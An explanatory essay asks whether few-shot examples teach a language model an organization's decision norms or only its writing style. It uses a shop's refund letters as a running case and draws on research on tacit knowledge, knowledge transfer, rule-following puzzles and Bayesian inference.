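# Do in-context examples teach a language model an organization's norms or only its style?

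## The question and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Organizations use these models to answer customers, sort applications and draft documents, and often want the results to pass for their own staff's work. To achieve this, they commonly show the model a few samples of past work. The samples affect the output, but it is much less clear whether they convey how the organization decides things or only how its letters sound.

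### Prompts and examples

A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Prompt engineering*, a typical prompt states the assistant's purpose and manner, then gives instructions, examples of inputs with the desired outputs, and any background material the model may need. A company writes these parts in advance. The customer's message comes after them and has less authority. Each pair of input and desired output is an in-context example, and few-shot prompting means giving the model a handful of these, with or without written instructions.

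*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, set out the method of few-shot prompting. It contrasted this with fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further, typically on thousands of examples or more, and so change its weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. Few-shot prompting leaves the weights unchanged. GPT-3 typically received between 10 and 100 worked examples, as many as would fit, then one new input, and continued the text with an answer. Examples can influence replies only while they remain in the text supplied to the model, as Aalto University's beginner lesson *In-context Learning* explains.

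In a small demonstration from the same lesson, a model translated three Finnish words correctly on two occasions, but it put an arrow between each word and its translation the first time and a hyphen the second. One example in an odd layout, with hash signs and a smiley at the end of each line, was enough to get the model to use that layout. People need this kind of help too. Brown and colleagues mention the request to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash", where a person would have to guess what the table should include.

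Organizations leave far more than that unsaid. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to think of its model Claude as a brilliant new employee who lacks "context on your norms and workflows". A norm is an organization's shared standard for what should be done, written or not. Giving the model the written rules helps only partly, because everyday practice only partly mirrors management's regulations. According to *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026), conventions that have developed in practice guide much of the rest.

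Some of what staff know about these conventions is tacit knowledge, which people use in practice but cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who named the idea, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Turning such knowledge into explicit words or rules is called externalization, and it has long proved difficult. Old letters seem to offer a way around this difficulty, because the company can paste in some good replies and let the model infer the norms without anyone having to state them.

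Software companies have built features that make a model write like a particular person or organization. Anthropic's *Tailor Claude’s responses to your personal style* announced a feature that builds a custom style from a user's writing samples, to match their preferences in tone and structure. Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, has a help page called *Custom Writing Styles* that describes output reflecting an organization's "voice, legal conventions, and formatting standards". These features mostly concern how a text reads. An organization that puts old refund letters into a prompt may well want more than a matching style, because each letter also contains a decision.

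### Eight refund letters

Suppose a shop wants a model to answer complaints, and the manager puts eight past exchanges in the prompt. In each, a customer lost money by relying on wrong advice from the shop and asked for a refund. The replies are all warm. The shop thanks the customer for writing, apologises for the trouble and grants the refund, which is always under 50 pounds. It never gives a reason for paying.

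The staff follow an unwritten norm. The shop pays when its own advice was at fault, whatever the sum, and otherwise the customer bears the loss. All eight letters conform to this norm, but they also conform to "refund small sums and refuse large ones", a rule that nobody at the shop believes in. Anyone who has only the letters and prefers one rule must therefore be relying on a prior view of which rule a shop is more likely to have.

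Now two new requests arrive. One customer lost £30 through his own mistake, without any advice from the shop. Another lost £400 by following the shop's bad advice.

| Rule | 30 pounds, customer's own mistake | 400 pounds, shop's bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| The shop pays when its advice was at fault | Refuse | Refund |
| Refund small sums and refuse large ones | Refund | Refuse |
| Refund everyone who asks | Refund | Refund |

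These are discriminating cases, test cases in which following the norm and copying the examples lead to different answers. The bottom row of the table shows why there are two. A model that pays out the 400 pounds seems to have grasped the norm, but a model that pays everybody would do the same, and the eight letters also fit that rule because none of them is a refusal.

Following the usual advice to developers would have helped with part of the problem. Anthropic recommends examples that "vary enough that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns", and OpenAI and Aalto University also recommend variety. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow here because the manager can only vary the features she has noticed, and she may not have noticed that all eight sums were small. The shop may also have no letter about a sum as large as 400 pounds in its files.

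### What an example might carry

A refund letter could convey at least four things to a reader who wants to write the next one. The first is format and tone, and the shop's letters are short and warm. The second is the habitual outcome, and eight letters together show that the shop usually gives the customer the money. Format, tone and habitual outcome make up surface style, which is everything a reader can copy without knowing why the shop did what it did. The third is the decision rationale, the reasons that made the decision right by the organization's own standard. The fourth is the set of values that determine which reason takes priority when reasons conflict.

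Lawyers have long had to separate these things, because courts in many countries must follow precedent, meaning past cases and their recorded decisions. *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists five parts that a judgment typically has: the facts, the legal question, the reasoning, the ruling on that question, and the result for the parties. The shop's exchanges have only the facts, in the customer's complaint, and the result.

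Legal theorists disagree about how much a court's reason for a decision matters in later cases, and they have stated the disagreement formally. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) represents a past case as a triple ⟨*X*, *R*, *s*⟩. *X* is the set of relevant facts on both sides, *R* is the court's reason, drawn from the facts favouring the winner, and *s* is the outcome. In the paper's example, an airline forbade a passenger to bring a pet crocodile on board. The crocodile was on a leash or in a cage, which favoured the passenger, but it was a safety or hygiene risk, and the court found for the airline on that ground. The decision therefore gives that risk priority over the leash or cage.

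Then a second passenger brings a dog that is also leashed and also a risk, but is an assistance animal. Under what Mullins calls the reason model, the court can't rule for her on the ground that the dog was leashed, because the earlier case ranked that reason below safety. It can rule for her on the ground that the dog is an assistance animal, which the earlier court never had to weigh. Under the rival "result model", the stated reason doesn't matter, and an old case settles a new one only if the new facts are at least as strong for the side that won.

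The shop's letters supply *X* and *s* but leave out the reason, *R*. If the missing reason is the bad advice, it doesn't cover the 30-pound request, but if it is the small sum, it does. Suppose the manager adds "because our advice was wrong" to all eight letters. The 400-pound request still contains a new fact, the large cost to the shop, and the reason model allows a later decision-maker to depart from a precedent because of such a fact. The decision then depends on the shop's view that its own fault counts for more than the expense, a value the eight letters don't test because they all involve small sums.

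A stated reason can also be broad or narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case of a person who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The manufacturer was liable, but the reason for liability could apply to beverages, consumables, articles for human use, or any object that could injure someone if its maker was careless. A court's reasoning usually supports one of these descriptions over the others. The scope of the shop's "advice" is also unclear. It might or might not include a wrong label on a shelf, and a friendly letter with a refund in it doesn't settle that.

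Staff may find the rationale hard to supply. The prompts in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a study of maths teachers answering students' mistakes, list the thinking behind a response as an example of expert tacit knowledge. When someone can state the reason, doing so seems worthwhile. Anthropic compares a bare instruction never to use ellipses with one that explains that a speech engine will read the text aloud and cannot pronounce them. Knowing the reason lets a reader avoid other unpronounceable symbols too, whereas someone given only samples that happen to contain no ellipses probably would not notice that there was a rule.

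### Defining norm uptake by behaviour

A model shows norm uptake when it decides as the norm requires in new cases, including those where copying the examples would give a different answer. For the shop, this means refusing the 30 pounds and paying the 400. Anyone can check these decisions without settling whether a language model can understand a norm.

The philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere draw a similar distinction in ethics, according to the UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service. They separate moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing those answers based on morally relevant considerations. They propose a test that changes both relevant and irrelevant details of a question. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but becomes acceptable when a surprise party is involved,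 while the day of the week makes no difference. In the refund case, fault is a relevant detail and the size of the sum is an irrelevant one.

A model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations may fail to capture the moral reasoning that real use demands. But a bad reason that gives the right verdict on one request will tend to give a wrong one on another, so a behavioural test can address this problem with more varied cases, including ones where good and bad reasons lead to different verdicts. The wording has to vary too, because May and his co-authors cite models that gave opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed from multiple choice to a brief open reply. Norm uptake in this behavioural sense comes in degrees, and a pass on two requests is weak evidence of it.

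### Two simple answers

One answer is that in-context examples teach a model only an organization's style. Respectable evidence supports this answer, and the best-known source is *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022).

Its experiments tested which features of the examples in a prompt improved a model's answers on standard tasks, such as labelling a review "positive" or "negative". Models kept up to 95% of the improvement when they had only the inputs, or only the set of possible labels, provided the format was right. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) split the benefit into parts and found a similar result. Most of the benefit came from the examples establishing which labels were available and how to write them. Little came from models getting better at telling cases apart, although ChatGPT did improve at this on tasks that compare two sentences. By analogy, the shop's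 letters would show the model what a complaint looks like and how a reply should read, and would give it only one label, "refund".

These studies tested older models on classification, which is quite different from handling complaints. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* also suggests that the examples taught the models little because the models had probably learned to link glowing reviews with the word "positive" before seeing any examples. But a model might have no way to learn a norm peculiar to one shop except from the example letters.

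The opposite answer is that examples teach the norm. OpenAI leans this way in its guide, telling developers that the model implicitly "picks up" the pattern in the examples and applies it. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the examples, and that models can learn truly novel tasks from a prompt. There is also a commonsense argument. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing has surely met the familiar idea that whoever gives bad advice should pay for it. Eight letters might only need to make that idea salient, much as they would for a sensible new employee. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a task from the prompt or recognizes one it already knows, but either would be enough for the model to take up a norm.

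However, Kossen and colleagues also found that models struggled to fully overcome the preferences they had acquired in training. If a model already leans towards pleasing customers, eight generous letters are unlikely to make it refuse anyone 30 pounds.

Results from recent models do not fully support either answer. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) examined seven models that decided requests using written rules and past cases. In four of the seven, decisions shifted towards the recorded outcomes of closely similar cases. In all six Claude and GPT models, the facts of past cases shifted decisions even when no outcomes were attached, so the cases affected more than tone. But wrong outcomes in the case store also carried over into the decisions of the seventh model, DeepSeek, as one would expect if it were copying the cases. Following a norm would have required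 it to reject those outcomes.

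## Field studies of know-how that did not transfer

Researchers have closely studied people's attempts to pass on know-how through documents and samples among laser physicists, in large companies and in photocopier repair teams. Newcomers often had the documents and still couldn't do the job. The reasons vary widely, and only some apply to a language model given eight refund letters as examples.

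### Polanyi on telling and pointing

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell, and his best-known example is recognizing a face. Most people can pick out a friend among thousands of strangers but can't explain how they do it. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he considered the objection that witnesses can tell what they know if given the right materials, since police had begun to have them put together likenesses from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. He replied that a witness still has to match the pictures to the face she remembers, and she can't say how she does that.

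Polanyi also thought that learning by example takes an effort of intelligence. When someone explains a word by pointing at a thing, the learner has to work out what the word refers to. A reader of sample letters likewise has to work out what they are meant to show, and success depends on the reader as well as the letters. Apprentices manage this all the time. Polanyi's claim concerns what people can put into words, and it took fieldwork to find out what else a learner needs.

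### The laser that nobody built from the journals

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, soon known as the TEA laser. It was fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how other laboratories learned to make one. He found seven in Britain that had built the laser or were trying to, and interviewed their members. He later interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain.

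Nobody Harry Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, using internal reports as well as journal articles. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Even then, the first attempt often failed, and the builders went back for another look.

Some scientists withheld information. One said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". But scientists who shared openly could also leave out something crucial, because even those with working lasers didn't fully understand them. One scientist had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked.

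In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins later gave an example of what the documents lacked. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor. A physicist working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, but the wire to the top electrode would be too long for the laser to work. A physicist who had visited another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams don't show how long a wire should be.

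The electrodes caused the opposite trouble, because one British group put great effort into a feature that hardly mattered. A laboratory had supplied equations for the electrodes' shape and given the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which the group found impossibly difficult. But another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Someone who studies the shop's letters and concludes that refunds must stay under 50 pounds makes a similar mistake.

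Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn to build the laser from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. This is probably a concern for companies, since the person who assembles a prompt may never have answered a complaint.

The study has limits, some of which Collins acknowledged. It covers a small set of laboratories in a new experimental field, which he thought was unusually well suited to his argument. He didn't claim that building the laser from publications was impossible. Pinch (2013) has since questioned some of the empirical examples behind Collins's account of tacit knowledge and the conclusions he drew from them. But the modest finding that matters here is that competent physicists had accurate documents and couldn't tell what was missing from them.

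### What a visit adds

A later case shows how much contact a transfer can take. For about 20 years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for the "quality factor" of sapphire, which measures how slowly a crystal's vibrations die away. Nobody elsewhere had got above about 50 million. According to Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, a group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian scientist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high value. The Glasgow group went on to try 20 ways of hanging a piece of Russian sapphire, then learned from Moscow that the piece wasn't as good as they had thought. They succeeded in June 1999, after another week working beside the same Russian scientist.

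Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that such visits can pass on:

- **Concealed knowledge** is what the expert keeps back, or what a journal has no room to print.
- **Mismatched salience** arises when the two sides attend to different features, so that the expert doesn't realize what the learner needs to hear and the learner doesn't know what to ask.
- **Ostensive knowledge** is easy to convey by pointing or demonstrating but not in words or pictures.
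- **Unrecognized knowledge** consists of habits that matter without the expert knowing it, which a visitor may pick up without noticing either.
- **Uncognized knowledge** covers abilities like speaking one's native language, which people exercise without knowing how.

The most obvious danger for the shop is mismatched salience. The manager may never mention that all eight customers had acted on bad advice, because to her that is what a refund case is. A reader without her background may notice the sums instead. Unrecognized knowledge could matter too. Suppose the staff always phone a customer before they reply, and the call often settles the decision. A trainee would pick up the habit in her first week, but the letters might show no sign of it.

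### Szulanski's survey of eight companies

Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, investigated why know-how often fails to move between units of a single firm, which may have less reason to keep secrets from each other than physicists in rival laboratories do. More than 60 companies expressed interest in his survey and eight took part in the main phase, among them Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. They provided 122 cases in which one unit had tried to adopt another's superior practice. The 38 practices included software development procedures and activity-based costing, and all required many people to work together. Szulanski sent questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the unit adopting it and a third party, and received 271 replies.

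The questionnaire covered nine possible barriers. One was causal ambiguity, uncertainty about why a practice works. The questions on this covered, for example, whether people knew why a given action led to a given outcome, and whether the manuals described precisely what staff did. Another barrier was a lack of absorptive capacity, the ability to recognize, take in and use new knowledge, which depends largely on what the recipient already knows. A third was an "arduous" relationship, in which the two units were distant and found it hard to communicate.

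Szulanski also used five measures of "stickiness", his word for the difficulty of a transfer. One combined delays, cost overruns and dissatisfaction, and the other four covered problems at successive stages. He used canonical correlation, a method that finds the weighted sums of the barriers and of the stickiness measures that correlate most strongly. The correlation was 0.87. A larger positive weight in the table means the barrier contributed more to the link with stickiness.

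| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | 0.54 |
| Causal ambiguity | 0.34 |
| Arduous relationship | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| Unsupportive organization | 0.10 |
| Practice unproven | 0.09 |
| Source seems unreliable | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| Recipient lacks retentive capacity | −0.25 |

The survey suggests that most of the trouble in transferring know-how had causes other than motivation, and that people who were willing to learn often didn't know how. Managers usually blamed motivation, citing jealousy between divisions, resistance to change, or the "not invented here" attitude.

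These weights are not precise estimates of causes, because the data are correlations among people's impressions and the survey missed most of the transfers that companies had abandoned. Missing answers limited the main analysis to 87 replies, although a second analysis with 142 ranked the same three barriers highest. Some of the questions also overlap, which probably inflates the correlation. One question about difficulty was whether the source could easily explain how it got its results, which is close to a question about causal ambiguity. Another was whether the recipient knew what questions to ask. But the difficulty questions also covered reluctance to share knowledge, and the source's motivation still received a weight of only 0.05.

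### The stories that technicians told

Julian Orr carried out the best-known study of how workers share know-how among themselves at Xerox, the parent of one of the companies Szulanski studied. Orr joined Xerox's research centre in 1979 to provide technical support, and by 1984, as Works in Progress recounts, he was studying the company's photocopier technicians as an anthropologist. The technicians solved their most baffling faults by discussion. The most instructive part of these discussions was what Orr called "war stories", accounts of how a technician had worked through an earlier fault. They told these over lunch, and in the middle of a repair when they knew many facts about the machine but couldn't yet say what was wrong with it.

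Geiger (2008) also explains in *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr* that Orr saw the job as maintaining a triangular relationship between the technicians, their customers and the copiers. A service manual covers only the copiers.

A war story is also an example, and a much richer one than a refund letter, because it can include the symptoms, the wrong guesses and the observation that ruled them out. The letter is more like a log entry that records which part the technician replaced. If the shop's staff argued for half an hour about whether to pay a customer, a reader would probably learn more from notes of the argument than from the polite letter that followed.

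### Copying what works before changing it

When nobody knows exactly why a practice works, a sensible response is to copy everything, including details that may not matter. Intel uses the same paint on the walls of all its chip plants, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*.

Sidney Winter and Szulanski developed this idea into a theory in *Replication as Strategy*. A company first explores to learn which features of its business are worth reproducing, knowledge they call the "Arrow core" after the economist Kenneth Arrow. *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (Organizations and Markets, 2009) explains that the company may then choose one successful outlet as a template, freeze it and try to copy it exactly. In *Getting It Right the Second Time* (2002), an article for managers, Szulanski and Winter warn that nearly all attempts at replication fail, and advise making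 changes only once the copy is running.

*Overcoming stickiness* (Szulanski and Jensen, 2004) followed efforts by Rank Xerox, Xerox's European subsidiary, to spread marketing practices over eight years. It compared transfers that used a working template with those that did not. The results supported the hypothesis that a template makes transfer easier. Using a template also helped to persuade people. *Template use and the effectiveness of knowledge transfer* (Jensen and Szulanski, 2007) reports on three successive efforts at Rank Xerox across 15 countries.

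Early changes seem to do harm. In *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, Jensen and Szulanski found that adapting a practice to local conditions made it harder to transfer across borders, the opposite of what they expected. They analysed 122 transfers, the same number as in Szulanski's survey, so this may not be independent evidence. Jensen also studied people who had bought the rights to build networks of Mail Boxes Etc. shops in 23 countries. The company gave them a 52-week plan. According to BYU News' *When innovation hurts*, Jensen concluded that licensees who change things before they understand the business can't innovate successfully.

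Methods other than copying can also work. IKEA didn't follow the rigid sequence of exploring and then freezing, according to research that Organizations and Markets describes. *Replicating Organizational Knowledge* (Baden-Fuller and Winter, 2005) describes two organizations that spread new practices by explaining the principles, with no working example to copy. In certain circumstances this was as fast and cheap as using a template, with results of similar quality. Innovation in Oil and Gas, in a piece with the same title that quotes the paper at length, identifies the two as a distributor of oil products and a French hotel chain. The paper also describes how Samuel Colt designed his arms factory from published accounts of mass production, without gathering the details of the federal armories that had perfected it. He could do this because the principles were clear and he had the background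 knowledge and motivation to apply them.

Few-shot prompting differs from the template method because a template in this literature is a working business, which the recipients watch repeatedly and whose staff they often borrow. Baden-Fuller and Winter hold that a template must contain all the relevant knowledge, even what the manuals leave out. This is plausible for a working business but not for eight example letters, which the business produced but which don't let the recipient observe how it operates.

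Copying the letters may still work well for the shop for a while if most new complaints resemble the old ones. Problems arise when copying the letters and following the shop's norms would lead to different replies, as with the 30-pound and 400-pound requests.

### Which level of a culture a letter shows

In *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985), the psychologist Edgar Schein divided an organization's culture into three levels, which differ in how much an outsider can see. Artifacts are the things anyone can observe, such as the office layout, dress code and paperwork. Espoused values are what members say they believe in, such as a promise on the website to put customers first. Underlying assumptions are beliefs that members take so much for granted that they seldom mention them.

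Schein warned that artifacts are easy to observe and hard to interpret. The Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, but nobody could learn from the shape alone that the Egyptian ones were tombs while the Mayan ones also served as temples.

A refund letter is an artifact, and it may also contain an espoused value, such as a statement that every customer matters. The assumption that a shop must answer for its own advice can appear only in the pattern of its decisions. The pattern shows this assumption only if the file includes cases where it affected the decision, and the shop's eight letters include none.

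*Theory in Practice* (1974), by the psychologist Chris Argyris and the philosopher Donald Schön, describes a related problem. When asked how they would act in a situation, people describe their "espoused theory". Their behaviour is governed by a "theory-in-use", which may be quite different, and they may not know that it is. An observer has to work it out from what they do.

This is a good argument for showing a model past decisions. If the manager wrote down her refund policy, she might describe the policy she would like to have, whereas the letters show what the shop did. But each letter contains both a decision, which comes from the theory-in-use, and an explanation written for the customer. The shop might call a payment "a gesture of goodwill" to avoid admitting fault in writing. A reader who trusted that phrase would conclude that the shop pays out of kindness, and would then pay the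 man who lost 30 pounds through his own mistake.

In one exercise, Argyris had people write out a difficult conversation in one column and what they had thought but not said in the other. An organization's files usually contain the conversation but not the unspoken thoughts.

### Can someone write the rest down?

The natural remedy is to put the missing knowledge into words. The management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka made this step central to his theory of how companies create knowledge. In his later model with Hirotaka Takeuchi, people can pass on tacit knowledge by working together, make it explicit (externalization), combine explicit knowledge from several sources, and absorb it until it becomes tacit again.

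Nonaka and Takeuchi's famous example is a bread machine. In 1985 the Japanese company Matsushita couldn't get its prototype to knead dough properly. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the team, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The engineers spent a year on trials and fitted ribs inside the dough case, which let the machine reproduce the movement. Nonaka and Takeuchi saw this as turning a craftsman's tacit skill into a specification.

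Haridimos Tsoukas, an organization theorist, argued in *Do We Really Understand Tacit Knowledge?* (2003) that Nonaka had misread Polanyi. In Polanyi's account, tacit knowledge is what a person relies on while attending to something else. Someone driving a nail attends to the nail and relies on the feel of the hammer in the palm. Tsoukas accepted that people can talk about their skills and draw each other's attention to parts of them. But he thought such talk produces a new description and leaves the skill as tacit as before.

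Collins came to a similar conclusion about part of tacit knowledge. In 2007 he and Rodrigo Ribeiro returned to the bread machine and argued that it doesn't contain the baker's knowledge, because its users still supply much of what a baker would know, including what counts as good bread. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is unspoken only because people keep secrets or don't realize what others need to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, and scientists may one day be able to describe it. Collective tacit knowledge, such as how to use a language properly, belongs to a society, and nobody knows how to make it explicit. Collins and Evans state in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* that people can gain tacit knowledge only through social interaction.

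The shop's norm seems to be mostly relational. The manager could probably explain in a sentence why she paid those eight customers and would refuse a ninth, so Nonaka's optimism looks justified for the rule itself. The collective part comes in when staff apply the rule. They have to judge whether a shrug from a sales assistant counts as advice, or whether a customer was foolish to rely on it, and their sense of this comes from living among people who give and take advice. A longer rulebook would help, but staff would need the same kind of judgement to interpret its new words.

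Trying to transfer know-how can reveal tacit knowledge. In *Replication after Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026) observed psychologists repeating earlier studies and found that they had to reflect on what should count as the same experiment and on the role of skill and experience. A shop that tries to teach a model its norm may discover the norm in a similar way, when a wrong answer makes the manager explain what is wrong with it. Language models can also help write down what experts know.

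### A newcomer and a model

Low motivation in the recipient is the easiest cause of failure to rule out when the recipient is a model. A model has no old routine to defend against head office, and it will process all eight letters if the prompt contains eight. The motives of the people who supply the examples still matter. They may pick whichever letters are easiest to find, and those letters may have been written to hide things from customers for legal reasons.

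The problem of unknown causes applies fully here, because the manager can't choose letters to show a feature she hasn't noticed. A new employee has the same letters and much more to learn from. For example, she overhears colleagues arguing about a claim and sees which claims they take to the manager. In Collins's terms, this gives her a chance to correct mismatched salience and pick up unrecognized knowledge, both of which require the two sides to spend time near each other.

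The model also lacks correction, and its errors are harder to notice than the laser builders' were. A group whose laser didn't work knew at once that it had missed something and telephoned for help. When a model wrongly refunds 30 pounds, its letter is still warm and well written, and the customer is unlikely to complain. Unless someone reviews the decision, nobody finds out that the transfer failed. Few-shot prompting by itself provides no equivalent of Szulanski's close relationship between units, since the examples are fixed before the customer writes. Organizations can change this by letting the model ask staff questions or by adding corrected cases to the prompt. Researchers have also begun to test whether models can learn by watching others act.

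A language model may do better than a person on absorptive capacity, the barrier with the largest weight in Szulanski's survey. A school-leaver in her first job may know nothing about refunds. A model has been trained on many complaints, shop policies and explanations of consumer law, and can use them to close Polanyi's gap. Learning from text would count as social interaction only in a stretched sense, so Collins and Evans might deny that the model has acquired tacit knowledge, but the shop only needs its decisions to be right.

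Prior knowledge can also hinder transfer. The negative weight in Szulanski's table means that units better able to retain practices had more difficulty, other things being equal. He suggested that they first had to unlearn what they were already doing. Kossen and colleagues similarly found that their models struggled to overcome preferences from training. A model could easily make this error with the shop's letters, because many real businesses refund small sums as goodwill and resist large claims. A model that learned of this practice in training might therefore have good reason to infer the wrong rule. An assistant who had come from one of those businesses might infer it too, but her new manager would probably hear about it within a week.

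## What a set of examples can and cannot settle

The shop's eight letters fit "refund small sums" as well as they fit the rule about bad advice, so a reader needs other grounds for choosing between the two. Philosophers have shown that this difficulty is general, and probability theory describes how a sensible reader can deal with it.

### Rules that fit every example

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman made up the word "grue". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, a thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the record supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the first emerald examined after that date should be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

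Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is not a reason to reject it, because whether a definition needs a date depends on the language one starts with. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before the date, green after) would need the date to define "green". His own solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more past predictions. The preference for "green" therefore comes from the history of the people making the prediction, not from the emeralds.

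Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a similar puzzle about following rules. Someone who writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 may be adding two each time, but those numbers also fit rules that continue differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out an example Saul Kripke used in 1982 to develop the puzzle. A woman who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so she should have answered 5.

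Kripke called the sceptic's suggestion "absolutely wild", but it fits all the sums the learner has done. In *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Sider quotes Kripke's remark that he had given himself "only a finite number of examples instantiating this function". The learner might reply that she also learned a general rule, but the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the rule in the same way.

Kripke's puzzle goes deeper than Goodman's, because the sceptic grants that the woman remembers everything she ever did or thought and still asks what made her calculations addition. The shop's manager could be in a mild version of this position. If nobody has ever claimed 50,000 pounds, perhaps nothing the manager has done or thought settles whether her norm covers such a claim, in which case the shop has no answer for a model to learn.

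*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) states a standard point in machine learning, that any finite set of training examples is consistent with infinitely many decision functions. The version space is the set of rules, among those a learner considers, that are consistent with the data. Each example removes the rules it contradicts. The examples settle the matter when all the remaining rules give the same answers. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) use this condition in *Beyond Prediction* to guarantee a unique rule in their experiments.

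Whether this ever happens depends on which rules the learner considers. If it considers only the three rules in the earlier table, one more letter is enough: a refusal to the customer who lost 30 pounds through his own mistake, which contradicts both "refund small sums" and "refund everyone". But if the learner also considers a grue-like rule, such as refunding losses caused by bad advice until New Year and refusing everyone afterwards, no letter written this year can exclude it.

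### Weighing the rules that remain

Nobody would take the New Year rule seriously, because it was implausible before anyone opened the file. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

*P*(rule | examples) ∝ *P*(rule) × *P*(examples | rule)

The posterior is the probability of a rule after the reader has seen the examples. It is proportional to the prior, the rule's probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability of the examples if the rule were true.

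Suppose a reader gives "refund small sums" a prior of 0.7, because many businesses work that way, and "our advice was wrong" a prior of 0.3. Suppose also that staff depart from their own rule 5% of the time. Under either rule, each of the eight refunds then has a probability of 0.95, and the whole set has a probability of 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. The odds therefore stay at 7 to 3, and would still be 7 to 3 after eighty such letters.

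Now the manager adds a ninth letter, in which the shop refunds 400 pounds to a customer who followed its bad advice.

| Rule | Prior | Probability of the ninth decision | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund small sums and refuse large ones | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.11 |
| The shop pays when its advice was at fault | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.89 |

The ninth letter helps distinguish the two rules when eighty others could not, because its decision is 19 times as probable under one rule as under the other. A Bayesian reader predicts the next case by averaging the rules' predictions, weighted by each rule's probability. For another 400-pound loss from bad advice, this reader would put the chance of a refund at 32% before the ninth letter and 85% after it.

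The choice of contrasting example also matters. Suppose the reader also considers a "refund everyone" rule, and gives a prior of 0.5 to the small-sums rule and 0.25 to each of the other two. The 400-pound refund now raises the probability of the advice rule only to just under 0.5, because a shop that refunds everyone would have paid too. A refusal to refund the 30 pounds would raise it to 0.86. But a manager looking for letters to be proud of is likely to pick ones with happy customers, which would leave out the more informative refusal.

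More examples help if the candidate rules sometimes disagree. In that case, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) note in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, the chance that a false rule fits all the examples shrinks exponentially with their number. If two rules agree on 80% of complaints, the chance that they agree on every complaint in a random sample is 17% for eight complaints and about 1% for twenty. But if the manager only picks cases of small refunds after bad advice, the rules agree on all of them, and more letters won't help tell the rules apart.

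### Do language models reason this way?

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that something like this calculation could explain why few-shot prompting works at all. To predict the next words of a document, a model has to work out what sort of document it is. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a concept. A prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" is an odd document, but a model can use the same skill to find the concept its lines share. Its prediction is then an average over concepts:

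*P*(output | prompt) = ∫ *P*(output | concept, prompt) *P*(concept | prompt) d(concept)

As the examples accumulate, the weight settles on the concept they have in common, and the model seems to have learned the task.

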